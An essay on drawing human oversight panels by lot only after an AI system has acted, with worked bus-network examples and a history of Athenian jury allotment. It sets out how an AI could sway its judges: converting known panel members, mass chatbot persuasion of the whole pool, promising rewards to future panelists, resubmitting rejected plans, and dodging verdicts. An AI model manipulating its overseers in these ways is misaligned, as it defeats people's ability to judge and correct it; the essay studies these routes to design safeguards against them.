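# Drawing the deciding panel by lot after an AI has acted

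## The proposal and the problem it answers

A late draw is a random selection of judges that takes place only after the party they will judge has acted. Anyone hoping to win the judges over in advance therefore faces a large number of people who might be chosen. Lotteries for public roles go back at least to Athens in the fifth century BC, and they were often meant partly to keep the powerful from fixing the outcome. The proposal applies the late draw to artificial intelligence. Where a group of people has the last word on what an AI system did, that group would be drawn by lot after the system has acted.

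This supposes that groups of people will direct AI systems, which mostly does not happen now. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, describe a few decision-makers making the consequential choices centrally. They argue for what they call collective control, in which the people a system affects would have a say at each stage, from whether to build it, through the choice of training data and objectives, to its behaviour once it is running. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, are more ambitious. They want the most powerful systems to pursue "the will of humanity", meaning every person's considered preferences over possible futures, though they leave open which rule should combine those preferences into one decision.

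One argument for involving the public is that people know better than experts what is good for them. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) examines this argument and argues that its defenders still have to show that involving the public would leave people better off.

In an early trial called Collective Constitutional AI, the AI company Anthropic had a roughly representative group of Americans write and rate principles for a model to follow. Its rival OpenAI paid 10 teams across 12 countries to try out ways of gathering public input, according to *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026). *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form of such a process. It starts with a remit (the question) and a constituent population, and ends with a decision by a representative subset of that population. Organisers generally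 choose the subset by lot.

A collective mandate is an instruction or verdict from a group of people that an AI should follow or answer to. The panel is the people who give the verdict, and the pool is the people they are drawn from, which may be a whole population or only volunteers. In Anthropic's experiment, people wrote instructions before the training that used them. In a late draw, the panel gives a verdict by approving or rejecting something the AI has already done.

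### Two ways to a good verdict

Suppose people rate what an AI system does, and its developer trains it towards whatever behaviour scores well. The score can rise because the system does more of what people want, or because people come to want more of what the system does, and the score alone doesn't show which happened. The second can happen without any malice or planning by the system, because training that rewards high scores favours whichever route reaches them more easily.

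*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a man called Bob. At each step, a system can either expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially dislikes conspiracy theories, so the system loses 100 points the first time it exposes him. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one gains 100 points because the ratings now come from the new Bob. Over any run longer than two steps, the best-scoring policy is to expose him every time. The numbers are invented, and with different ones, exposing Bob could fail to score best over a short run. But Carroll and colleagues also show that, under weak conditions, scoring each moment by the person's view at that moment always creates an incentive to influence the person if the run is long enough.

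Reward lock-in is the problem with the obvious fix, which is to hold the system to what people wanted at the start. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, a system bound to his initial preferences will feed him conspiracy theories for good. A therapy chatbot bound to a patient's first-day preferences could keep encouraging habits of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question. Groups have the same problem, and they may also be bad at foreseeing what they will object to. These are good reasons to let people judge the AI after it has acted, by the preferences they have then, but waiting also gives the AI time to influence them.

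A second toy case concerns the choice of who gives the verdict. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies systems that learn their goal while pursuing it. It calls the learning process riggable if the system's own behaviour can change which goal it should expect to end up with. In its example, a child asks one parent which career to follow and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier to succeed in than medicine and is worth 10 points to medicine's 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so the child chooses the career by choosing which parent to ask, and learns nothing from the answer.

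If a coin instead decides whose answer counts, and is tossed only after the child has finished talking to both parents, the child can no longer pick the judge. Without any persuasion, its average result drops from 10 to 5.5. But the child can still try to persuade the father, and once he also says "banker", the coin makes no difference. The late draw relies on it being much harder to persuade everyone in a pool of a million than in a pool of two.

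### Targeted and broad influence

Targeted influence is effort spent on particular people because they are, or are likely to be, the deciders. Waiters use it when they recognise the newspaper's restaurant critic and bring her the best cut and a free dessert. Broad influence is effort that shifts the opinion of everyone who might be a decider. The restaurant uses it when it advertises all over town, so that any resident who turned out to be the critic would already think well of it.

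An AI can improve its standing with everyone who might be drawn for the panel by acting better, which is unobjectionable because the panel is there to judge how well it acts. It can also do so by promoting itself to all of them, and drawing the panel after the AI has acted does nothing to separate the two. It is easy to credit the late draw with too much, since it removes only the advantage of knowing who will be on the panel.

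AI systems somewhat blur the distinction between broad influence on the pool and influence aimed at the panel's members. A chatbot that already talks with much of the pool could tailor its arguments to each person. This is still broad influence, even if it feels personal to each recipient, because the effort does not depend on who will sit on the panel. How useful each kind of influence is to the AI, before and after a late draw, depends on the sizes of the panel and the pool.

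### The order of events

With a late draw, things happen in this order:

1. Someone fixes the rules: the question for the panel, the pool, the panel's size, the method of the lottery, and what follows from each verdict.
2. The AI acts.
3. The lottery picks the panel from the pool.
4. The panel hears the matter.
5. The panel decides.

By contrast, the members of a standing panel, such as a board with multi-year terms, are in place before the AI acts and will probably still be there next time. The AI can know their names and interests and have a record of what has swayed each of them. Favours it does them this year can influence their decisions next year.

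Drawing the panel by lot before the AI acts solves part of this problem. Nobody can pack the panel with friends, and if it serves only once, there is less of a record to study. But the AI can still find out the names before it acts and target those people, just as it could target a standing board. The organisers might keep the names secret, which could work well for as long as the secret held. Drawing the panel after the AI acts avoids relying on secrecy, because there are no names to leak while the AI is acting.

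A draw is late only in relation to a particular act. If an AI drafts a town's transport plan, a lottery then picks the panel, and the same AI summarises the evidence for the panel and answers its questions, the draw comes after the drafting but before the other work. Everything said above about known names applies to that later work. Something similar happens when panels recur and members can serve again, because someone who sat in March is already known before the April draw.

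### Sortition and the reasons for it

Sortition means filling a public role by lot. Athens chose most of its magistrates and all its jurors this way, common-law courts still use it to find prospective jurors, and in recent decades governments have used it to recruit citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people discuss a policy question and make recommendations. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) describes the simplest version, in which every member of a pool of *n* people has the same chance, *k*/*n*, of being chosen for a panel of *k*. A panel of 100 from a town of 100,000 gives each resident one chance in a thousand. Organisers of real assemblies usually pick from volunteers, who do not mirror the population, and they impose quotas, which are required numbers of people from groups such as age bands. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*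 (2024) points out that no selection method can give every volunteer an equal chance under such quotas.

Advocates defend sortition on many grounds. *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution*, from a research programme that Gil Delannoi, Oliver Dowlen and Peter Stone organised, lists about seven, including psychological benefits. Two come up constantly. One is resemblance, meaning that a random panel should look and think roughly like the public it represents. The other is resistance to capture, meaning that powerful interests find it hard to get their own people chosen or to gain a hold over those who are. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (2024), however, follows the sociologist Engelstad in naming representation and fairness as two main advantages, without mentioning corruption.

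A panel drawn by lot can resist corruption without being representative, as Bagg (2024) argues in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*. Closely matching a large public takes a sample in the thousands. A trial jury is far too small for that but can still be hard to corrupt. Many historical lotteries drew on a small and unrepresentative circle. In the French Third Republic, for example, deputies reached the budget committee through a lottery among deputies, and *Bridging the Gap* (2019) argues that such procedures served to keep party factions from capturing young institutions. Dowlen (2009), in *Sorting Out Sortition*, finds the lot's main value in its "arationality", which keeps bad reasons out of the choice by keeping out all reasons.

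Drawing the panel late is meant to protect it from capture, and the case for doing so does not depend on the panel resembling the public. A panel drawn late from an unrepresentative pool might be safe from influence beforehand and still give a verdict that most of the public would reject. Matching the panel closely to the public, in turn, would not by itself prevent bribery. A designer who wants a panel that is both representative and protected from capture has to secure each property separately.

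### Four questions for any lottery

Most lotteries, past or present, are not late draws in the full sense, and those that come close differ in important details. Four questions reveal these differences.

An agent can exploit even a perfectly fair lottery if it can change what the result means before the draw. Armstrong and colleagues give a chess example. A fair coin that the agent cannot predict decides whether it plays white or black, and it earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent may swap the rewards, so that it earns the point when the other side wins. It does so, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning. Drawing the panel after the AI has acted has the same weakness if the AI can influence the wording of the panel's question, the boundaries of the pool or the consequences of a verdict before the names are drawn.

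Whether the draw came after the AI acted depends on which act the panel is judging, as in the transport example. Even if the lottery runs late, the panel is in effect known if someone can work out the result early or guess that the same thirty willing people always turn up.

Once the names are out, the targeting that the late draw prevented becomes possible again. Romance Porrot, then a political science student, wrote in the blog post *Heads or Tails?* (2016) that nothing stops lobbies from influencing citizens after their selection. The usual remedies are to keep the time between draw and verdict very short or to sequester the panel, keeping it out of contact with interested parties until it has decided. Both get harder as the question gets harder, because the panel may need weeks of teaching. The teachers could also influence the panel, and Bagg's main worry about handing legislation to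 randomly chosen citizens is the power this would give to whoever trains and guides them.

Anyone who can't influence the panel's members before the draw may instead try to influence the whole pool, the people who decide who is in it, the officials who run the lottery, or whoever acts on the verdict. The value of that last option depends on how much power the panel has. Ovadya and colleagues grade such arrangements from level 0, where an organisation decides everything alone, to level 5, where a democratic system decides even when and how to consult people. At level 1 the panel only advises, and the organisation interprets the advice as it likes. At level 3 the panel's decision is binding. An AI facing a level 1 panel would do better to try to influence the organisation, however late and fair the draw.

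## A worked example: influence on a panel of 101

An AI runs the bus network of an imaginary city with a million residents, and it has redrawn the routes. If asked, 45% of residents would approve of the new routes and 55% would not. A panel of 101 residents decides by majority, so approval takes 51 votes. For simplicity, members vote according to the opinion they held before the panel met, and the AI can, with enough effort, convert a particular person from rejecting the routes to approving them.

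### When the AI knows the panel

Suppose the city named the panel before the AI acted, and 45 of the 101 members approve of the routes. The AI needs six more votes. Converting five members gains it nothing, because 50 votes still lose, but converting a sixth changes certain rejection to certain approval.

An early lottery would sometimes pick a panel with 51 or more supporters instead of 45, and the AI would then not have to do anything. The AI needs about 5.9 conversions on average across all the panels a lottery in this city could pick.

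### When the lottery comes afterwards

With a late draw, each resident has a chance of 101 in a million of serving, or about 1 in 9,900, at the time the AI acts. The number of supporters on the panel then behaves like the number of heads in 101 tosses of a coin that lands heads 45% of the time. The chance of approval is the chance of 51 or more heads:

P(approval) = Σ C(101, *i*) × 0.45^*i* × 0.55^(101 − *i*), summed over *i* from 51 to 101, ≈ 0.156

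Here C(101, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* people out of 101. A normal approximation gives a quick check. The mean number of supporters is 101 × 0.45 = 45.45, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.45 × 0.55) ≈ 5.00. On a continuous scale, "51 or more" begins at 50.5, which is 1.01 standard deviations above the mean, and 15.6% of the area under a normal curve lies beyond that point. So the AI has about a 16% chance of approval without influencing anyone.

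Suppose the AI now converts six residents. A converted resident changes the verdict only if the lottery picks that resident and the other 100 members split 50–50. The chance of being picked is 0.000101, and the chance of the split is C(100, 50) × 0.45^50 × 0.55^50 ≈ 0.048. The chance of both is about 0.0000049 per resident, so six residents add about 0.000029, or 0.003 percentage points. When the AI knew the panel, six conversions added 100 percentage points, about 34,000 times as much.

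### Moving the whole pool

To change its chances noticeably, the AI has to move opinion across the city. If support rises from 45% to 55%, the expected number of supporters on the panel is 55.55 and, by symmetry with the calculation above, the chance of approval is about 84%. This requires converting 100,000 people.

The first of those conversions adds about 0.0005 percentage points to the chance of approval. A conversion in an evenly divided city adds about 0.0008 points, because the other members are then more likely to split 50–50. Unless people get harder to convert along the way, an AI that finds the first conversion worthwhile has a reason to continue well past the halfway mark.

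A small pool makes all this much easier, and a citizens' assembly may have only a couple of thousand volunteers. Suppose 1,700 people have volunteered for the bus panel, the AI knows their names, and 765 of them (45%) approve. Each pick slightly changes the mix of people left, so the exact tool is the hypergeometric distribution. *Representative Committees of Peers* (Meir, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2020) uses it for random committees in general. Its spread is smaller, 4.85 votes instead of 5.00. The AI starts with a 15% chance of approval, and converting 170 people, for a total of 935 supporters, raises it to 85%. Even six conversions add about 1.8 points, roughly 600 times what they add in a pool of a million.

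Most of that gain depends on the AI knowing who volunteered. If it doesn't, and volunteers hold much the same opinions as everyone else, a resident it converts at random is no more likely to be on the panel than if the draw were from all residents. A late draw from volunteers therefore needs the list of volunteers to be confidential, which brings back some of the reliance on secrecy that a late draw otherwise avoids.

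The city could also require more than a bare majority, as Venice did when it elected its doge. If approval took 61 votes, the 100,000 conversions that bring support to 55% would leave the AI with a 16% chance of approval, the same as it had at the start under simple majority. The higher threshold would also block many plans that a modest majority of residents wanted.

### Scoring by the share that approves

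The result of a majority vote changes abruptly at 51 approvals. A developer who trains an AI on approval might prefer a smoother score, the share of the panel that approves. With this score, we can calculate the exact effect of drawing the panel after the AI has acted.

Let *N* be the size of the pool, *k* the size of the panel and *A* the number of people in the pool who approve. Under a uniform draw, each approver has a *k*/*N* chance of serving, so the expected number of approvers on the panel is *A* × *k*/*N*. Dividing by *k* gives their expected share of the panel, *A*/*N*, which is the approval rate of the whole pool. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* gives the same general result, that a group making up x% of the population will on average hold x% of the seats. In this city the expected score is 45% whatever the size of the panel.

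Converting one member of a known panel raises the score by 1/101, or about one percentage point. Converting one resident before a late draw raises the expected score by one millionth, which is *k*/*N* times as much, where *k* is the size of the panel and *N* the size of the pool. The late draw therefore makes converting any one person less valuable, but converting everyone still raises the score from 45% to 100%, as it does with a known panel.

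A similar dilution protects elections that use decoy ballots, which look real to a vote buyer but are not counted. In the model in Parkes, Tylkin and Xia's *Thwarting Vote Buying Through Decoy Ballots*, when decoys go out at random, the value of each purchase is proportional to the share of ballots that are real. If one ballot in ten is real, a purchase is worth a tenth of what it would be without decoys. They also consider a buyer rich enough to swing the election anyway, and random decoys do little good against that buyer.

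### What it costs to persuade people

Whether the dilution deters anyone depends on the cost of persuading one person. If a full score is worth *V* to the persuader, persuading a member of a known panel is worthwhile if it costs less than *V*/*k*, and persuading a resident before a late draw is worthwhile only if it costs less than *V*/*N*. Suppose each percentage point of the score is worth $100,000, so that *V* is $10 million. Persuading a member of the known panel is then worth about $99,000, and persuading a resident before a late draw is worth $10.

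In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to talk with a political chatbot, and got 55 conversations. Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation, so nearly all of the $3.68 per conversation went on recruiting people. In one of their survey experiments, a conversation raised support for a policy by about 13 points immediately and about 5 points a month later. Using the lower figure, they estimated a cost of $74 per persuaded voter, or $48 if they recruited people through a paid survey site, compared with $100 for conventional video advertising.

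At any of these prices, the persuader in the example would not try to influence the city. But if getting people to show up costs nothing, as with a chatbot that residents already use every day, each conversation costs only 5 cents. With one person persuaded in every twenty conversations, that is $1 per persuaded resident, well under the $10 each is worth. Talking once to all million residents would cost $50,000 and bring in $500,000. The late draw would make the campaign far more expensive than talking to 101 known people, but the persuader would still gain $450,000.

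The same conversations would have a large effect on the majority vote. If every resident had one, and the effect were as large as in the experiment, support would rise to 58% immediately afterwards and settle at about 50% a month later. A panel that voted at once would have about a 95% chance of approving, compared with 50% for one that voted after a month. This is a reason to leave some time between the AI's last contact with the pool and the vote, though a month's delay would not remove the whole effect.

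These figures may overstate the chatbot's influence. Chen and colleagues assumed that it would be as persuasive outside a survey as inside one, but they divided the effect of the video advertisements by 100. Reaching people was also hard. Of 8,253 people who saw an advertisement offering payment, only 73 said at least two things to the chatbot. But the models they tested are old, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that newer ones are more persuasive than elite debaters. The main remaining obstacle is probably reaching people, which a system with a large existing audience can already do.

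### Promises to future panel members

The dilution applies to effort that the AI spends before the draw, but not to a promise that falls due afterwards. Suppose residents learn that every panel member will receive $1,000 if the panel approves the routes. The promise costs at most $101,000, the same as with a known panel, because only panel members are paid. Parkes and colleagues point out that vote buying becomes possible when voters can sell evidence of how they voted, so a secret ballot helps against ordinary bribes. It helps less here, since payment depends on the panel's public verdict. The better protection is that a bribe offered to a million people is hard to hide. It would be easier to get away with a subtler incentive, in which panels recur and past members visibly did well after approving what the AI did, giving future members much the same reason to approve.

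Drawing the panel early and keeping the names secret has its own weakness, because the members know who they are. *Sophisticated Attacks on Decoy Ballots* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada, 2017) shows how a buyer could exploit this in an election where only some ballots count and only the holders know which. The buyer offers everyone a choice between a high price and a modest one. Both are paid only in the districts where the fewest people ask for the high price relative to the number of real ballots. People with worthless ballots do better asking for the modest price, because asking for the high one makes their own district less likely to qualify. People with real ballots ask for the high price and thereby reveal themselves. Before a late draw, no such scheme can identify the deciders, because even they don't know they will serve.

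### Riggable and influenceable learning

The example so far has treated approval as a prize. Armstrong and colleagues instead treat human answers as information about what the AI's goal should be, and they give two definitions of interference by the AI with that information.

Their AI chooses actions using a rule called a policy, π. Everything it does and observes makes up a history *h*. A reward function *R* gives each complete history a number. Once the history is complete, a learning process ρ assigns probabilities to the possible reward functions, written P(*R* | *h*, ρ). The AI does not know which environment μ it is in, and ξ denotes its initial beliefs about this.

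A learning process is unriggable if the average goal that the AI should expect to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows. In symbols, write *e*(*h*) = Σ P(*R* | *h*, ρ) × *R*, summed over reward functions, for the average goal after history *h*. The process is unriggable if

Σ P(*h* | π, ξ) × *e*(*h*), summed over histories,

has the same value for every π, and if this remains true from any later point in the history. Otherwise it is riggable.

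Being uninfluenceable is a stronger condition. There must be a rule η that fixes the probabilities of the goals in each environment, independently of what the AI does, such that

P(*R* | *h*, ρ) = Σ P(*R* | η, μ) × P(μ | *h*, ξ), summed over environments.

In an uninfluenceable process, the world already determines the goal, and the AI's actions can only help it find out which world it is in. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse does not always hold. Usage varies a little in the literature. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes uninfluenceable learning as learning whose expected output is the same whatever the agent does, which is closer to the definition of unriggable here.

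The child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor can illustrate both. If the parents are certain to agree but the child doesn't know which career they would name, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals an existing fact. If instead each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other, the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But it is influenceable, because when the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of parent settles the goal. If the child knows in advance that the parents would give these answers, the process is riggable.

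If the AI's goal is to get a high approval score from the bus panel, that goal never changes, so the process passes both tests even though the AI has every reason to try to change the voters' opinions. The definitions are useful here only if the verdict decides between two goals, one under which the new routes were right and one under which they were wrong. If the AI knows who is on the panel, it can raise the probability of the first goal from 0 to 1 by converting six people. If the panel is drawn after the AI acts and the AI cannot change opinions, that probability is 0.156 under every policy, so the process is unriggable. If the AI can change opinions in the pool, it can raise the probability to 0.84, and the process is riggable again.

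Strictly speaking, a single conversion fails the test, even though it moves the probability by only 0.0000049, because the definition does not allow for degrees. Armstrong and colleagues suspect that any process humans can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, and they end by wondering whether any useful processes are "almost unriggable". A late draw from a large pool could plausibly qualify if persuasion is expensive, but probably not if the AI can talk to everyone for a few cents each.

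They also simulated a riggable learner on a small grid, where the agent can walk to a parent to ask whether to be a banker or a doctor, and then to a square with money or a stethoscope. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. Until it asks, its goal counts as half banker and half doctor, so taking the money earns it 4.9, but by the parents' standard it has earned −0.1. An AI that expects the bus panel to reject its routes would have a similar reason to avoid the verdict if the absence of a verdict counted as partial approval. The city should therefore fix the date of the draw in advance and give the AI no control over it.

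Their remedy is to have the AI pursue the goal that people would have given it if nobody had switched it on. For the bus routes, the AI would aim for the verdict of a panel from a city it had never talked to. No one can convene that panel, although organisers could come closer by drawing members from residents who have had little contact with the system. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes directly limiting how far a system may shift a person's preferences or beliefs. Such a limit would restrict broad influence, which drawing the panel late does not, but someone would have to measure the shift and decide how much is too much.

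### Panel size and chance verdicts

Without any influence, a panel of 101 approves the routes about one time in six, although most residents dislike them. The approving share on a panel of this size typically differs from the share in the city by about 5 percentage points, and halving that difference takes four times as many people. *The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this, in which the panel size needed for a given degree of closeness does not depend on population size. This helps the late draw, because widening the pool from one million to a hundred million makes effort to influence any one person a hundred times less valuable without making the panel noisier.

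The effect of panel size depends on the kind of influence. The last column below assumes that the AI knows the members and that about 45% of them already approve.

| Panel size | Chance of approval at 45% support | Chance of approval at 55% support | Conversions needed with a known panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 37% | 63% | 1 |
| 101 | 16% | 84% | 6 |
| 401 | 2% | 98% | 21 |
| 1,001 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 51 |

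Larger panels make lucky approvals rare, and they are harder to win over one member at a time. But a successful citywide campaign also sways them more reliably. With 1,001 members, moving support from 45% to 55% takes the AI from almost certain rejection to almost certain approval. For the same reason, Parkes and colleagues conclude that if decoys go out at random and the buyer is rich enough to swing the vote, the best defence is to issue a single real ballot and hope that the buyer misses it. In the city, 100,000 conversions would raise the AI's chance of approval by only 10 percentage points with a one-person panel, against 69 with a panel of 101, but the one-person panel would approve the unpopular routes 45% of the time.

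Meir and colleagues measure the harm from chance errors by counting the people who disagree with the outcome. Rejecting the routes disappoints 450,000 residents and approving them disappoints 550,000, so a panel of 101 disappoints about 465,600 on average, 3.5% more than a vote of the whole city would. The worst-case excess is 32% for a panel of three, and it shrinks roughly with the square root of the panel size. For large panels the worst cases are near-ties, because chance rarely overturns a lopsided majority. If only 30% of the city approved, a panel of 101 would approve less than once in 10,000 draws.

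The panel size needed also depends on the complexity of the question. Brustle and colleagues study panels that divide a budget among several projects, where the size needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of projects. A panel judging an AI on twenty separate counts would need many more members than one voting yes or no on a bus map.

The AI can also win approval by chance if it keeps trying. If it can resubmit the same unpopular routes to a new panel each time it loses, it has an 82% chance of at least one approval in ten attempts, without persuading anybody. A city that uses late draws needs a rule against repeatedly resubmitting rejected routes.

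## Athenian courts and drama contests

For much of the fourth century BC, Athenian courts used something close to a late draw. The city had no professional judges. Litigants argued before a few hundred citizens, who settled law and fact together and voted the same day, so anyone with a case coming up had good reason to win jurors over beforehand. Athens already picked its jurors by lot, but over several decades it moved the draw closer to the trial.

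### Anytus and the fixed courts

The best-known story of jury bribery comes from *The Athenian Constitution*, a description of the city's government that Aristotle or one of his students wrote around 330 BC. After the Spartans retook the fort of Pylos in about 409 BC, some citizens prosecuted the Athenian general Anytus for losing it, and he got off by bribing the jury. According to the book, he was the first person to do this.

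Aristotle tells the story alongside a complaint about Pericles, who had introduced pay for jurors. Critics said the pay brought in common people and made the juries worse, and Aristotle adds that bribery began after this. But Pericles had been dead for twenty years by the time of the trial, so pay can't be the whole explanation. Aristotle was also writing some eighty years after the trial, and he doesn't mention how many jurors Anytus bribed, how much he paid them or how he found them.

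Athens drew 6,000 jurors by lot every year, as Malkin and Blok (2024) describe in *Greeks Drawing Lots*. In the 420s, the city then seems to have assigned each juror to one court for a long period. Carawan (2015) argues this in *Praxagora's Court Reform and the Kleroteria*, based on Aristophanes' comedy *Wasps*, whose jurors are old army friends from neighbouring districts. Anyone with a case in their court could learn who would hear it, and finding those jurors may have been easy. The lottery may have been fair, but it took place too early to prevent this.

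The Greek verb for bribing a jury, *dekazein*, contains the word for "ten". One explanation is that bribers dealt with jurors in groups of ten when the city still sorted jurors into ten panels at the start of the year.

### Moving the lot closer to the trial

Historians infer the dates of the reforms from jokes in comedies and from excavated objects, because no ancient source gives them. In Carawan's reconstruction, jurors of the late 390s held a token with a letter marking their section. A yearly lottery in the local centres decided who would serve, and on each court day a simple draw in the agora, the main square, matched sections with courts. A litigant could still find out who belonged to a section, but he could no longer predict which section would hear his case.

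Jurors learned to cheat this system. In Aristophanes' *Wealth*, from 388 BC, a slave jokes that men who often sit on juries are keen to get their names down under many letters. A man with tokens for several sections had a better chance of a paid seat. Carawan suggests he could also steer himself towards a case where someone was offering bribes.

Moving the main lottery to the agora, on the day of the trial, prevented much of this, because jurors now had to appear in person and enter the lottery individually. Carawan dates the move to a little before 370, because two fragments by the comic poet Euboulos seem to refer to it. In one, the machines used for drawing lots are among the goods on sale in the agora. The other, which Carawan prints in full, is a riddle about a statue, hollow from head to foot, that gives birth to men one at a time.

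Much of this is inference. The joke about letters is good evidence that letters existed and that people abused them, but poor evidence of how the city handed them out. Carawan thinks the letters followed home districts, so that every jury had a regional mix, while Sterling Dow, the archaeologist who first worked out how the machines operated, assumed that the city assigned them at random. The overall direction of change is much more certain, from the jurors in *Wasps*, who know which court they belong to, to jurors around 330, who left home without knowing whether or where they would serve that day.

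### A juror's morning around 330 BC

Aristotle describes the final system in chapters 63 to 66 and often gives the reason for a step. Any citizen over thirty could serve if he owed the state no money and had not lost his civil rights. Each juror carried a boxwood ticket with his name, his father's name, his deme (village or city district) and one of the first ten letters of the alphabet. The letters divided the jurors of each of Athens' ten tribes into ten sections of about equal size.

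Each tribe had its own entrance to the courts, with an official in charge of its lottery. At each entrance stood ten chests for tickets, a vase of lettered counters and a supply of coloured staves. Another official had already drawn lots to give each court sitting that day a letter. These letters started from lambda, the eleventh, so that nobody could confuse them with section letters.

Each juror dropped his ticket into the chest for his section. An attendant shook the chests, and the official drew one ticket from each. The owner of that ticket became the section's ticket-hanger and hung up the rest in a column. Aristotle explains that the city chose him by lot because a permanent ticket-hanger might tamper with the results.

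The official then put in the dice, one white die for every five jurors he needed and black dice for the rest. He drew them one by one, each for a group of five men. If the die was white, all five went to the courts; otherwise they went home with their tickets.

The *kleroterion*, or allotment machine, held the tickets. Kenyon's English translation of Aristotle has "rooms" where the Greek has *kleroteria*, but archaeologists have since identified them as upright stone slabs with rows of slots for the tickets. Each machine had five columns, one for each section, so a tribe with ten sections needed two machines. This matches Aristotle's count of twenty for the city's ten tribes.

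Suppose the courts need 1,500 jurors. Each tribe has to supply 150, which is thirty rows of five. If 300 of its members turn up, their tickets fill sixty rows, and the official uses thirty white dice and thirty black, giving each man an even chance of serving. Because a different ticket-hanger fills each of the five columns, one dishonest hanger could not put five friends in the same row.

Each juror whose row came up then drew a counter from the vase and held it out so that the official could see the letter. The official dropped the juror's ticket into a chest for the court with that letter. Aristotle says this was done so that the juror would go to the court he had drawn, not one he preferred, and so that nobody could collect jurors of his choice in a particular court.

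At the barrier, an attendant checked the juror's counter and gave him a staff in the colour of his court. The same colour appeared on the lintel over the court's door, so a juror who slipped into another court could be identified by his staff. His ticket went to the right court in its chest, and officials there used it to call him up for his pay.

The city matched courts with presiding magistrates only after every court was full of jurors. One box held dice in the colours of the courts and another held dice with the magistrates' names, and two officials drew from them in turn. According to Aristotle, the purpose was to keep magistrates from knowing which court they would have. Magistrates presided over the cases they had brought to court, so this lot apparently also settled which jury heard which case.

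The magistrate then drew ten tickets, one from each tribe, and drew five from those ten. One of the five men chosen ran the water-clock that timed the speeches, and the other four counted the votes. Aristotle says they were chosen by lot so that no one could tamper with them beforehand. The remaining five men arranged for the jurors to be paid in small groups, to avoid a crush.

In these chapters, Aristotle writes about packing courts and tampering with officials, but he never mentions bribes to ordinary jurors. Modern historians infer, reasonably, that the whole procedure was connected with bribery.

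The number of lots is also puzzling. Carawan calls the layers seemingly redundant, and some scholars think the ceremony mattered for its own sake. Or the later lots may have protected against cheating in the earlier ones. Suppose a corrupt official fixed one tribe's counters so that a litigant's friends all went to the same court. The friends would make up only about a tenth of the jury, since every tribe sent men to every court. If ten courts were sitting, the magistrates' lot would send the litigant's case to that court only one time in ten. Venice later chained lots together on a larger scale to elect its doge. In both cities the protection depended on people watching the draw, whereas some computer networks now use public randomness that no official can alter.

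### Numbers, pay and secret votes

Athens also relied on large juries. Private claims of up to 1,000 drachmas went to 201 jurors and larger ones to 401. Most public cases had about 500 jurors, and for the most important the city combined two or three courts to make 1,000 or 1,500. Aristotle thought that a few people were easier to corrupt than many. *Aristotle and the Law Courts* (Mirhady, 2006) traces this view through several of Aristotle's works.

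A jury's size alone gave limited protection against bribery. A juror earned three obols a day, and a drachma was worth six obols. A litigant with 1,000 drachmas at stake needed 101 votes out of 201. If he knew who the jurors were, he could offer 101 of them almost sixty obols each, or about twenty days' pay, before the bribes cost more than the case was worth.

When jurors were drawn by lot on the day of the trial, the litigant had to bribe men who might end up in another court or go home. Suppose that 2,500 citizens turned up (an invented figure). To expect half of his jury to be bribed, he would have to bribe half of the crowd, and 1,000 drachmas would come to less than five obols each. This dilutes his bribes far less than in the bus example, but enough to ruin his plan.

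He would also have to keep far more people quiet. The penalty for bribery was death, according to a speech by Isocrates. If one man in 200 reported him (also an invented figure), he would be exposed about 40% of the time after approaching 101 jurors, and almost every time after approaching 1,250. I suspect the risk of exposure deterred bribery more than the cost did, though no source compares the two.

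A litigant who bribed a juror also could not check how that juror voted. Each juror received two bronze ballots, one with a pierced stem for the prosecutor or plaintiff and one with a solid stem for the defendant. He closed his hand over the stem as he voted so the litigants could not see which ballot he was using. A litigant could still promise a reward to whoever ended up on the jury, as in the bus example, but he would have had to announce the offer to a crowd.

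Any city or state that uses juries picks them after the offence, but Athens also waited until the litigants had prepared their cases before drawing jurors by lot. In private disputes that had already gone to arbitration, officials sealed the evidence, the pleadings and the relevant laws in jars, and neither side could use anything else at the trial. By the time anyone knew who the jurors were, the litigants could change little except their speeches.

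Speeches could still powerfully influence a jury. Mirhady notes that Aristotle's *Rhetoric* includes arguments that popular courts are easier to manipulate than single judges, and that when Aristotle calls a judge corruptible, he is thinking particularly of emotion. A good speaker could make 500 jurors angry without knowing who they were, though a water-clock limited his speaking time.

### Offices for sale and favoured contractors

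*The Athenian Constitution* also records abuses outside the jury lottery. Athens used to leave some of its lotteries for public office to its 139 demes, many of them very small. In chapter 62, Aristotle writes that the demes "used to sell the elections", and that the city therefore began drawing these officials from whole tribes, except for members of the Council and guards of the dockyards, whom the demes continued to choose.

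Moving the lottery to the tribe made the pool larger. A lottery among a few dozen neighbours who know each other is easy to fix, and they may be happy to share the money. Taylor (2007), in *From the Whole Citizen Body*, infers from the change that offices were harder to sell at the tribe level.

She also mentions that the orator Aeschines accused his rival Demosthenes of bribing other men in his deme not to stand for the Council, so that the lot would fall on him. The accusation may be slander, but the method would have worked, because even an honest draw has to pick a man if he is the only one in the pool.

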